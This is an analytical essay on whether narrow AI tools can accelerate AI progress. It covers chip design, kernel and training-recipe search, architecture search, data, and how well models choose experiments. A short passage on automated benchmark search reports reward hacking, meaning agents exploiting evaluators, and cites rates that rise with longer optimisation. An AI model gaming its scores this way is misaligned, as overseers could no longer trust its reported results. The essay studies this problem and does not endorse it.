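| Fabrication of the first chips | Late 2025 to the first half of 2026 | The factory |
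| Testing and programming | First half of 2026 onwards | Engineers and AI models |
| Installation | From the end of 2026, more widely in 2027 | Production and work in data centres |

The published accounts disagree on some dates. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were running on the chip early in 2026, but Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports that the first chips came back from the factory in May. OpenAI's headline figure is nine months from the first circuit code to tapeout, when the finished design goes to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, start counting when OpenAI began hiring the team and get about 16 months.

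In an interview for Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, compares the nine months with 18 months to two years before AI. Nobody knows how much of the difference is due to AI. Ho also credits a very talented team, which made its work easier by avoiding difficult new technologies such as stacking circuits in three dimensions. The speed may also have left weaknesses in the original design, since a revised version of the chip reportedly delivers up to 25 percent more performance per watt.

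Suppose, generously, that AI cut this part of the work from 18 months to nine. About 15 of the 24 months between the first concept and the first installation fall outside it. If those 15 months would have been the same without AI, the whole round shrank from about 33 months to 24, a cut of just over a quarter. A tool that did the remaining nine months' work instantly would still leave about 15 months.

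AI can shorten some of that remaining time too. When the first chips arrived, OpenAI's models began writing kernels for them. According to Infobae, one attention kernel went from 0.31 percent to 88.94 percent of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours. AI can also help with the software that factories use. Substrate, a semiconductor company, used AlphaEvolve to make its simulations of lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, several times faster, according to Novikov and colleagues. But faster simulations don't shorten the physical steps of manufacturing.

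Verification is harder to speed up than design. Engineers can replace a faulty kernel with the old one, but fixing a faulty chip may require another manufacturing run. For the final checks before tapeout, OpenAI relied on the standard industry tools, and Ho says there is "no real alternative today".

A chip improvement also has to be large enough to be worth installing. Ho wouldn't manufacture a chip that was only 2 percent better than the last, because replacing all the installed chips would cost too much. A kernel that makes training 2 percent faster can go into the next training run, but small chip improvements have to accumulate until they justify a new generation.

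If a kernel search and its checks take two weeks, a company can complete about 50 rounds in the two years that Jalapeño needed for one round of chip design. But each round of kernel search leaves less to gain. A kernel that already reaches 88.94 percent of the chip's limit can become only about 12 percent faster. A new chip can raise that limit. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak as the Nvidia systems used for comparison. Chip design can therefore matter as much as kernel search, even though it completes far fewer rounds.

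Companies also overlap their rounds. OpenAI's second chip is approaching tapeout before the first has entered service, and a third is in development. This overlap lets new chips appear more often than every two years, but each still takes about as long to make as before, and lessons from running the first in data centres will probably come too late for most of the second's design. Models change much faster than chips. OpenAI began the design work with o3-mini in early 2025 and finished the project with forerunners of GPT-6 Astra.

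Goldie and Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to speed up this loop. Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that the company wants to cut chip design from years to weeks, and that by January 2026 it had raised $335 million at a valuation of $4 billion with fewer than ten employees. Lightspeed, one of its investors, describes the aim in *Ricursive Intelligence* as "closing the loop between AI and the hardware that fuels it". Critics quoted by Peddie object that self-improving AI has so far worked only for narrow tasks. Even complete success at chip design would not change the factories that make the chips or the data centres that use them.

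Faster design could have a larger effect on cost. Sequoia Capital, another investor, says in *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* that designing a chip for a 3-nanometre process costs $600 million to $650 million, and that 50 to 70 percent of that is human labour. Without the labour, the cost would fall to between $180 million and $325 million. More companies could then afford chips made for their own models, although they would still have to wait for a factory to make them.

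## Which sources of AI progress narrow tools can reach

Kernels and chips are two of several sources of AI progress. Developers also buy more hardware, change how models learn and how their networks are structured, improve the training data, write new tasks for models to practise on, and find ways to get better results from finished models.

As with kernels, automated search needs a way to score each change using little compute. If the search has to run on small models, its gains must also hold on large ones. There must also be enough room for improvement. The table gives rough answers on whether each source meets these conditions, and they are firmest for kernels and training recipes.

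| Source of progress | Can a machine score a change cheaply? | Does a small test predict the large-scale result? | Room for gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hardware | Partly for chip designs, not for factories or power supply | Only partly, until the chip exists | Large, but money, factories and electricity set the pace |
| Better use of hardware | Yes, by timing it | Usually, if the test uses the real chip and matrix sizes | Limited by each kernel's ceiling and share of the work |
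| Training recipes | Yes, within minutes on a small model | Over modest increases in size; unproven for the largest models | Small for most single changes |
| Architectures | Partly, after hours of training per candidate | Uncertain, since the largest known gain grew with scale | Occasionally very large |
| Data | Yes, by training small models on each version | Uncertain, since large models may need less filtering | Large in the past, but web text is finite |
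| Reinforcement-learning environments | Yes for success at the task, not for wider benefits | Uncertain | Large in recent years |
| Methods applied after training | Yes, if a program can check the answers | Developers can test on the finished model itself | Large so far, often at a higher running cost |

### What one faster kernel can save

AlphaEvolve made a kernel 1.23 times as fast, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. This implies that the kernel originally took about 5.3 percent of the training time. If its original share was *f*, the speedup saved *f* × (1 − 1/1.23), or about 0.187*f*. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives *f* ≈ 0.053.

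Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would therefore save only about 5.3 percent of the training time. This estimate is rough because Google reported the actual saving as a round number. If the actual saving was between 0.5 and 1.5 percent, the maximum saving would be between 2.7 and 8 percent.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026) point out that a kernel running at 50 percent efficiency can at most double its speed. For a kernel with a 5.3 percent share, doubling saves about 2.7 percent. They expect AI to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while the easily improved parts still have room to improve, then slows as the other parts hold it back.

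### Automated search for training recipes

A training recipe covers the choices developers make about how a model learns, such as how strongly each error changes the network. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used a system he called autoresearch to let a coding agent work on such choices by itself. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. The agent's job was as narrow as a kernel search, since it had to lower the validation loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it didn't see in training.

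According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent experimented on a model of depth 12, and its changes also worked together on one of depth 24. They cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, which is 11 percent in total, or about 0.6 percent per change. Changes must work at more than one depth to qualify for the leaderboard of nanochat, Karpathy's project for training small language models. But the larger model was still small, so the result is weak evidence about the largest models.

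In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another public project. The agent then tuned settings and also added new components to the network, and the time fell to 1.65 hours.

Recursive, a different company from the chip designer Ricursive Intelligence, built a larger system that runs many lines of research at once. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports new records on three benchmarks.

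| Task | Measure | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model for five minutes on one GPU | Validation loss in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| Train a small model to a fixed validation loss | Training time | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 GPU kernels | Average score, with 1.0 as the estimated optimum | 0.699 | 0.754 |

Recursive's system made its clearest gain on the five-minute task, which uses Karpathy's setup. The previous record came from a public project involving dozens of people and hundreds of their agents. That project's recipe needed about 1.3 times as much training time as Recursive's to match Karpathy's original overnight run. The system improved the separate training-time record by less than 3 percent, and on kernels it closed 18 percent of the gap to the estimated optimum.

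Recursive also started the system from a plain transformer with a loss of 1.059. The system reduced the loss to 0.9344, still slightly better than the public record. The company acknowledges that the language models behind the system may already have learned many of the published techniques, so the result shows that the system can combine techniques effectively but doesn't establish that it can invent them.

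The company picked benchmarks with clear scores, little random variation and evaluators it could protect against reward hacking, all of which favour automated search. Even so, it had to remove minor reward hacks from the previous record before comparing results. Longer searches make this problem worse. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found that the rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4 percent after 10 optimization steps to 57.8 percent after 100.

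It is uncertain whether such recipes matter for real models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 leading models tried to improve the optimizer, the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its network. Some runs used eight GPUs for eight days. The company is still not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of contest scale up or that developers would use them in real training.

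### Automated search for architectures

An architecture is the design of a network, and testing a new one takes longer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built a system called ASI-ARCH to search for better forms of linear attention. In a standard transformer, attention compares every piece of a text with every other piece, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the work. With linear attention, the work only doubles, and researchers are trying to make linear attention as good as standard attention.

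The system proposed designs, wrote the code, trained the models and analysed the results. It ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Of these designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, a human-designed form of linear attention. The researchers retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and counted 105 as "state of the art". The project took about 20,000 GPU hours.

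"State of the art" has a limited meaning here, because the researchers used DeltaNet as their main standard of comparison throughout. They trained only the top five designs at 1.3 billion parameters, and compared those with DeltaNet and two other human designs but not with an ordinary transformer. The best of the five averaged 52.01 on 14 tests, against 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. The weakest of the five averaged 51.11, below Mamba2.

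These margins are small enough for a single test to matter. Gated DeltaNet, another human design, scored 6.6 points below DeltaNet on one reading test, which alone lowered its average by almost half a point. The best design's 0.97-point lead over DeltaNet is therefore encouraging but not overwhelming.

The search also relied on human research. The team gave the system a database drawn from about 100 papers. When a language model classified the sources of the system's ideas, it traced about half of them to this database. The number of designs that met a fixed standard for success grew steadily as the system ran more experiments, but the best design didn't necessarily keep improving at the same rate.

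The search started with small models because larger ones take much more computation to train. A run at 1.3 billion parameters used 65 times as many parameters and 15 times as much text as one at 20 million, so it needed roughly 1,000 times as many calculations. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which applies automated search to architectures, data and training algorithms, also reports that each architecture trial takes hours of GPU training. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), AI agents that run on GPT-6 Astra get only 80 rounds, but they start by testing models with about 150 million parameters. Their tests are closer to realistic sizes, but they make far fewer attempts.

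### Where past efficiency gains came from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that most past progress did not come from changes that help models of every size equally. If it had, small tests would be enough. The paper tries to explain an earlier estimate that algorithmic efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a model in 2023 needed 1/22,000 of the computing a 2012 model needed to reach the same performance.

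Ablations on a small transformer measured how much extra computing it needed to perform equally well without each improvement. Most improvements were worth less than a factor of two. Together they were worth less than a factor of ten, and they helped about equally at every size tested.

Two other changes became more valuable as computing budgets grew. The larger was the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in sequence. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 computing budgets gives a factor of 352.

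The other change was a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, a team led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting more of any increase into model size. In 2022, the Chinchilla paper found that model and data should grow together. By 2023, this correction gave a gain of about 3.7 times. Multiplying the gains from both scale-dependent changes by 2.6 for everything else gives a total of about 3,360. The two changes account for 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale, which is the natural way to divide up gains that multiply.

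The Chinchilla rule shows how a small-scale search can miss an improvement. At the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, the Chinchilla and Kaplan rules were almost equally efficient, so a search confined to those sizes would have found little benefit from switching. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might harm small models but help large ones. A search that keeps only what works on small models would discard those methods.

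The 88 percent estimate depends on a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which discusses an earlier version of these figures, objects that the estimate extrapolates the trend across five orders of magnitude of computing power. The experiments also left out improvements in data, which may have been just as important.

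If the finding holds, some apparent algorithmic progress is really growth in hardware. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, developers who used the same modern architecture every year would appear to gain 63 percent a year in efficiency when compared with an LSTM, but nothing when compared with an ordinary transformer.

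### Data, practice tasks and finished models

Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress, though he thought new architectures and optimizers had begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They combined public training recipes with public datasets, both from 2019 to 2025. At their largest computing budget, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, while better recipes, including architecture changes, made it 3.7 times as efficient.

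This favors narrow tools. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, observes that automated researchers could test many past data improvements just by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. One recent dataset already relies on a program that predicts which texts will improve a model.

But the 12-fold gain may be smaller for leading models. Patel and Han used very small models, which have little capacity to spare for poor text. A large model may do better with more text of lower average quality than with several passes through a small, carefully filtered set. They also suggest that recipes mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable. Efficiency tests on small models don't measure this benefit.

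Filtering also can't create new web text. Developers can use AI to write training data, but Patel and Han did not study how well that works. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that models would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an intelligence explosion but probably not stop it from accelerating.

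After pretraining, models practise in reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks with automatic rewards, such as repairing a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. According to Patel and Han, much of the progress of the past two years came from this kind of training. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that most environments can also serve directly as tests of the model. A search can therefore get its score with almost no extra work. But the score doesn't measure whether practice at one task makes the model better at others, particularly AI research.

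Automated search has reached this stage too. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a language model's ideas for pretraining and post-training into code and tests them on many GPUs at once. The system was built to run these tests because language models often produce ideas that look plausible but don't work.

Methods applied after training include better instructions, access to tools and more time to reason. They suit automated search because developers can try them on the full-size model without retraining it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with these methods, and with making finished models cheaper to run, than with architectures, because the results are easier to check. The gains can be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which involved both new training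 and longer thinking, improved models as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have. However, reasoning models cost considerably more to run.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can also look like a huge efficiency gain. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities at 3 percent of the training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the recent efficiency gains in running models to this technique. But somebody has to train the larger model first, so distillation does more to reduce the compute that existing abilities require than to produce new ones.

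### Whether small gains are enough

Lambert argues that "automatable research is too narrow" to set off a rapid takeoff. An agent can improve a single metric such as validation loss, but that doesn't always make a model more useful to people. In post-training, he says, over 90 percent of the difficulty is in getting the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. The best researchers make many ideas work together, which he considers a very different skill from optimizing a single score.

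Lambert also recalls AutoML, an earlier wave of tools that automatically chose architectures and settings. It attracted immense hype during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but never changed his job. The comparison is only partly fair, because those tools mostly chose from options that people had listed, while today's agents can write new components. Lambert expects AI to automate much of engineering and basic model research, but he doubts that this will produce new paradigms and expects progress to look more linear than exponential.

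Drexler argues in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that narrow tools can improve every part of AI development at once. Small gains can then multiply. Twenty changes that each make training 5 percent more efficient would together make it about 2.65 times as efficient (1.05²⁰).

In practice, improvements often overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested separately, they measured a gain of 7.9 times, although the individual gains multiply to 21.7. Similarly, in Patel and Han's results, the gains from data and recipes multiply to 44, but the two together improved efficiency by only about 15 times over six years, or 1.57 times a year. If the twenty changes overlapped as much as those of Gundlach and colleagues, their combined gain would be about 1.9 times instead of 2.65.

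When faster kernels speed up different parts of the same training run, their savings add rather than multiply, and speeding up each kernel can save at most the time it originally took. Five kernels that each take 5.3 percent of the training time could save at most 26.5 percent in total.

Even with this overlap, small gains could add up to a lot if a search kept finding them. The 22,000-fold estimate works out to an efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year. Karpathy's first round cut training time by 11 percent, and nine such rounds would match a year of that progress if the changes also worked on large models. His second round cut training time by 8 percent, but two rounds are too few to show how quickly the gains run out.

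Lambert's doubt about new paradigms is harder to answer with multiplication. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone accounts for 72 percent of the efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. ASI-ARCH shows that a search can produce new architectures, but its best one beat DeltaNet by about a point. Nobody has shown that this advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did.

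## Whether choosing experiments requires a general AI researcher

Even when the search is automated, people still choose the problem, decide what a result means and abandon approaches that aren't working. Researchers call the skill behind these decisions research taste. If general AI researchers are the only AI systems that can have it, people using narrow tools will still have to handle some of the most important steps in research. They would have less to do if a narrow tool could choose experiments well, or if running enough trials made choosing well unnecessary.

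### The parts of research taste

Taste includes at least four abilities.

- Framing a question. "How can training be faster?" is too vague to test. "Does this kernel lose accuracy because it rounds numbers differently?" tells a team what to measure.
- Predicting which experiment will pay. A team with twenty ideas and enough computing for three has to choose before it sees any results.
- Reading an ambiguous result. If a model's accuracy falls slightly, the change may have done harm, or the run may just have been unlucky.
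- Dropping a dead end. After several failed fixes, a researcher has to decide whether the next one is worth its cost.

The value of predicting which experiments will succeed is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a lab can run 100 experiments a month, and 2 percent of those it picks lead to an improvement. If better predictions raise that share to 6 percent, the lab gets six improvements a month instead of two. Getting six at the old rate would take 300 experiments, so the better predictions are worth as much as tripling the lab's experiment compute.

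In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) likewise treat taste as a multiplier on experiment compute. They add that time and hardware aren't interchangeable, because more time lets a team learn from each result before choosing the next experiment, while more chips only let it test more ideas at once. The calculation also assumes that all six improvements are equally valuable and don't overlap.

### Prediction as a narrow tool

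Programs chose experiments long before language models existed. Bayesian optimization, a standard method for tuning training settings, starts with a few trials and fits a statistical model to the results. The model predicts the score of every untried setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The method then calculates each setting's expected improvement, which is the average gain over the best result so far, counting any worse result as zero gain. It runs the setting with the highest expected improvement, updates its predictions and repeats.

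Suppose the best loss so far is 3.00, and lower is better. The model predicts a loss of 2.98 ± 0.01 for setting A and 3.02 ± 0.10 for setting B. The expected improvement is (*b* − μ)Φ(*z*) + σφ(*z*), where *b* is the best loss so far, μ is the predicted loss, σ is the uncertainty, and *z* is (*b* − μ)/σ. Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the area under the curve to the left of *z*. The formula gives 0.020 for A and 0.031 for B. The program therefore tries B, although B's predicted loss is slightly worse than the current best, because its actual loss could be much lower.

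This captures one part of taste, which is weighing a small, safe gain against a large, risky one. But Bayesian optimization normally chooses among settings that people have already specified. It can't compare two ideas described in words.

Language models can predict better than chance which of two research ideas will do better on a set of benchmarks. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that combined a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with an agent that looks up relevant papers. In natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, the system chose correctly 64.4 percent of the time and beat human experts by a large margin, in a comparison that involved 25 experts in total. Its accuracy was 63.6 percent on unpublished ideas, some of them written by an AI system, so it wasn't just remembering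 published results.

Such a predictor doesn't have to be a frontier model. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), small models trained on many such comparisons matched or outperformed frontier models. The approach also works outside AI research. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024), a model tuned on the field's literature did even better than general ones. The models were also right more often when they were confident, so a lab could act on the confident predictions and ignore the rest.

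A predictor with 64 percent accuracy can still be useful, because a program can screen far more ideas than a lab can test. Suppose 2 percent of a large pool of proposals are good, and the predictor ranks a good proposal above a bad one 64 percent of the time. Suppose also that its scores for good and bad proposals follow bell curves of equal width. If the lab tests the top 100 of 1,000 proposals, about 4 percent of those tested should be good. If it tests the top 100 of 5,000, the share rises to about 6 percent, triple the share in the original pool, as in the earlier example.

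This calculation is optimistic. Wen and colleagues compared pairs of ideas and didn't test how well their system picks a few winners from thousands. Some ideas may rank at the top of such a list because the predictor mistakenly overrates them, much as bad kernels can score well when the evaluator is faulty. Mule and colleagues haven't yet shown that their models improve a real process of generating and choosing ideas, and their training data covers only NLP.

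Recent general models also make useful forecasts, but they are worse at ranking their own ideas. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven NLP papers published in August and September 2026. Working alone or as a team of copies, each model proposed five small experiments per paper and set a threshold for each result. It then estimated the chance of passing each threshold and ranked the five experiments. A separate agent attempted all 415 experiments, regardless of rank.

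Kanke measured the forecasts by their Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always predicting the usual pass rate. Although the agents had searched the literature and read the code, they forecast no better than a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the written plans. This suggests that forecasting can be separated from the rest of research, which a narrow tool would require.

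The rankings were less impressive. In 38 percent of cases, an agent's first choice was the experiment that three AI auditors valued most, compared with 20 percent for a random pick. Choosing the experiment the agent had written down first worked about as well. Kanke did not include human researchers for comparison, and only models judged quality.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 percent on 92 pairs, while human researchers would agree with each other an estimated 77 percent of the time. A model that disagrees with experts could still be right about which experiment will work, so this doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues' result.

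### Choosing a series of experiments

A researcher chooses experiments one after another and learns from each. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well AI models do this on eight tasks, such as selecting data for pretraining. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and the same coding agent always wrote and ran the code. This limited how much a model's programming skill affected its score. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

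The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts.

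Since December 2025, the multiplier of leading models has doubled about every three months, so the newest models reach an expert's result much sooner. Their scores at the end of the budget, ignoring how much computing they used, have doubled only every 14.6 months.

Opus 5.5 is a general model, but its job here was quite narrow. People had chosen the question and supplied a score that was quick to calculate and had little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from the slightly older Opus 5.0 on four of the tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though the drop isn't statistically significant with so few tasks. The lower figure may also understate how the model compares with people who can't see the score, because the human baseline came from experts who could.

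The models were weaker at reading ambiguous results. In the strongest human runs, the researchers first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was due to luck. It also rarely abandoned an idea halfway through, partly because it bundled several training runs into one experiment.

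None of 540 submissions from the models contained a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined or adapted known methods. The human experts didn't invent anything new either, so the lack of invention doesn't distinguish the models from people on problems of this size.

### When volume can replace taste

If experiments take little enough time and compute, a lab can do without good predictions of which ones will work. Karpathy's agent, for example, found 20 useful changes in 700 experiments, a success rate of just under 3 percent. The low rate hardly mattered because the agent completed an experiment about every four minutes.

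With a 2 percent chance of success per trial, a lab needs 114 trials for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. With a 6 percent chance, it needs 38. If each trial takes five minutes, the higher success rate cuts the total time from nine and a half hours to just over three. If each trial occupies the lab's whole cluster for a week, it cuts the time from more than two years to about nine months. If each trial is a full training run that takes months, even 38 trials are infeasible.

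Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case where running many experiments worked. The problem was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers compared the weak supervisor's performance with that of the strong model when trained on correct answers, and measured success as the share of that gap recovered. Two people recovered about 23 percent in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells.

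A large set of proposals also needs variety, because a thousand versions of one idea are worth little more than a few. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with more than 90,000 research proposals. Six language models read the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of AI and proposed new work, which the researchers compared with papers that people published in 2026. The proposals' ideas matched those in the papers only 18 percent as closely as the papers' ideas matched one another. Making the pool of proposals up to 17 times larger helped at first, but the score levelled off far below that of the human papers.

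The models often found the problems that people went on to study, but had much more trouble proposing the concrete methods that people used. A proposal that matches no human paper could still be a good idea that people had overlooked, so Zhong and colleagues also asked experts to review proposals without knowing who had written them. The proposals that matched no human paper did worst. The models tested include lightweight ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the results may understate what the strongest models can do.

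Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research without good research taste. In its account, most progress is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. People could spend nearly all their time setting directions while Claude does the rest. This is plausible for engineering and tuning, but Gundlach and colleagues attribute a very large share of past efficiency gains to the transformer, which fits the account less well. If a few rare ideas matter that much, the choice of direction may affect long-run progress more than the number of experiments does.

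### Whether AI ideas survive execution

Generating many proposals is useful only if someone can tell which ones will work, and proposals that look good on paper can disappoint in practice. Chenglei Si and colleagues showed this in two linked studies, which Kanke summarises. In the first, reviewers rated language models' ideas as more novel than expert researchers' ideas in blind comparisons. In the second, researchers carried out ideas from the first study, and the models' advantage disappeared. Zhong and colleagues describe the same result more cautiously, saying that the advantage narrowed.

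A likely reason is that a reviewer can tell from a proposal whether an idea is unusual but not whether it will beat existing methods, and some ideas are unusual because they don't work. The expert reviews in *IdeaTaste* fit this explanation, since AI proposals came closest to human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success.

This gap makes it risky to train or select AI systems by how much reviewers like their ideas. It also explains the appeal of predictors such as the one by Wen and colleagues, which are trained on results instead of opinions. But these predictors can be trained only on research with comparable results, and many important questions have no benchmark.

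### Two open questions without a fixed score

The argument that research taste needs broad understanding is strongest for open-ended questions, because a researcher has to know what would count as an answer, what other people have tried and why anyone would care. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general agents could handle such questions.

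Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. An agent received each paper's central question without its methods or findings. The original authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

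For one question, the agent had to find out whether a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, breaks down into separate traits that people can measure, and control by changing the numbers inside the model. For the other, it had to design an alarm for models that make predictions from tables of data. The alarm had to go off when new data made a model less accurate, but stay silent when the data changed harmlessly.

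Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional GPU credits, its own computer and full web access. The six days included a 24-hour extension that the researchers granted after the agents submitted drafts that fell short of the agents' own standard. People also fixed a software bug and asked for clearer writing, but they gave no advice on the research.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' early approaches. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6.

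Both agents committed too early. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it settled on one method after five hours, when a quick test gave some positive results. The alarm agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, using small tests on mostly artificial changes to the data. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it decided that the alarm it was looking for couldn't exist and wrote a paper saying so. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

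The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. These reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started again with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their money for model calls unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, to check whether the model or the surrounding software had caused the poor results. This agent clearly improved on the earlier attempt by finding a real dataset to test the alarm on. But its experiments were still too small to settle the question, and it made no new contribution. It spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

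The agents in these tests were already general. They had broad knowledge, could perform almost every step of research and decided for themselves what to do next. Their failure shows that generality and autonomy don't guarantee taste, but not how much generality taste requires. People had also framed both questions, so the tests provide little evidence about whether an agent could have found a question worth asking.

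Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. The agents had to produce a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have pushed the alarm agent towards its negative conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They released the reviews and most of the records so others can check their interpretation, and they plan to test newer models on more papers.

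An earlier test found a similar weakness even when a score was available. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five published papers, removed the method each proposed and asked an agent running on GPT-5 to devise its own. The agent improved on the existing methods in 1 of 15 attempts.

Newer models do better at small, open-ended proposals. Of the 415 experiments in Kanke's study, the AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those were also non-obvious extensions of the original paper, and about 5 percent of all the experiments that ran opened a new direction. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed two thirds of the non-obvious extensions, so models that seem equally competent can differ in what they choose to study.

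Anthropic has tested models on a smaller decision, choosing the next step in an investigation. It picked 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone off course, showed a model the session up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and the later Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time. But on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. A model like this could help a researcher who is stuck, but a lab that always followed its advice would lose many good decisions.

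### Taste in forecasts of AI progress

Taste has a large effect on some forecasts of how fast AI will improve, including the AI Futures Model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Jaffe and Sherburn explain that the model assumes taste improves by a certain amount for each step in general capability. One possible outcome is a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone is enough to keep progress accelerating.

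Jaffe and Sherburn measured general capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In their tests, the compute multiplier used to double with every 15.7 points on this index. Since December 2025, it has doubled with every 4.6 points. When they put the newer rate into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

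They call these results naive extrapolations. The calculation assumes that taste improves as quickly in real AI development, with its large clusters and unclear results, as it does on tasks with one chip and a quick score. It also equates taste with the ability to choose experiments for a given problem. If the ability to choose problems improves more slowly, the true effect on the forecast will be smaller.

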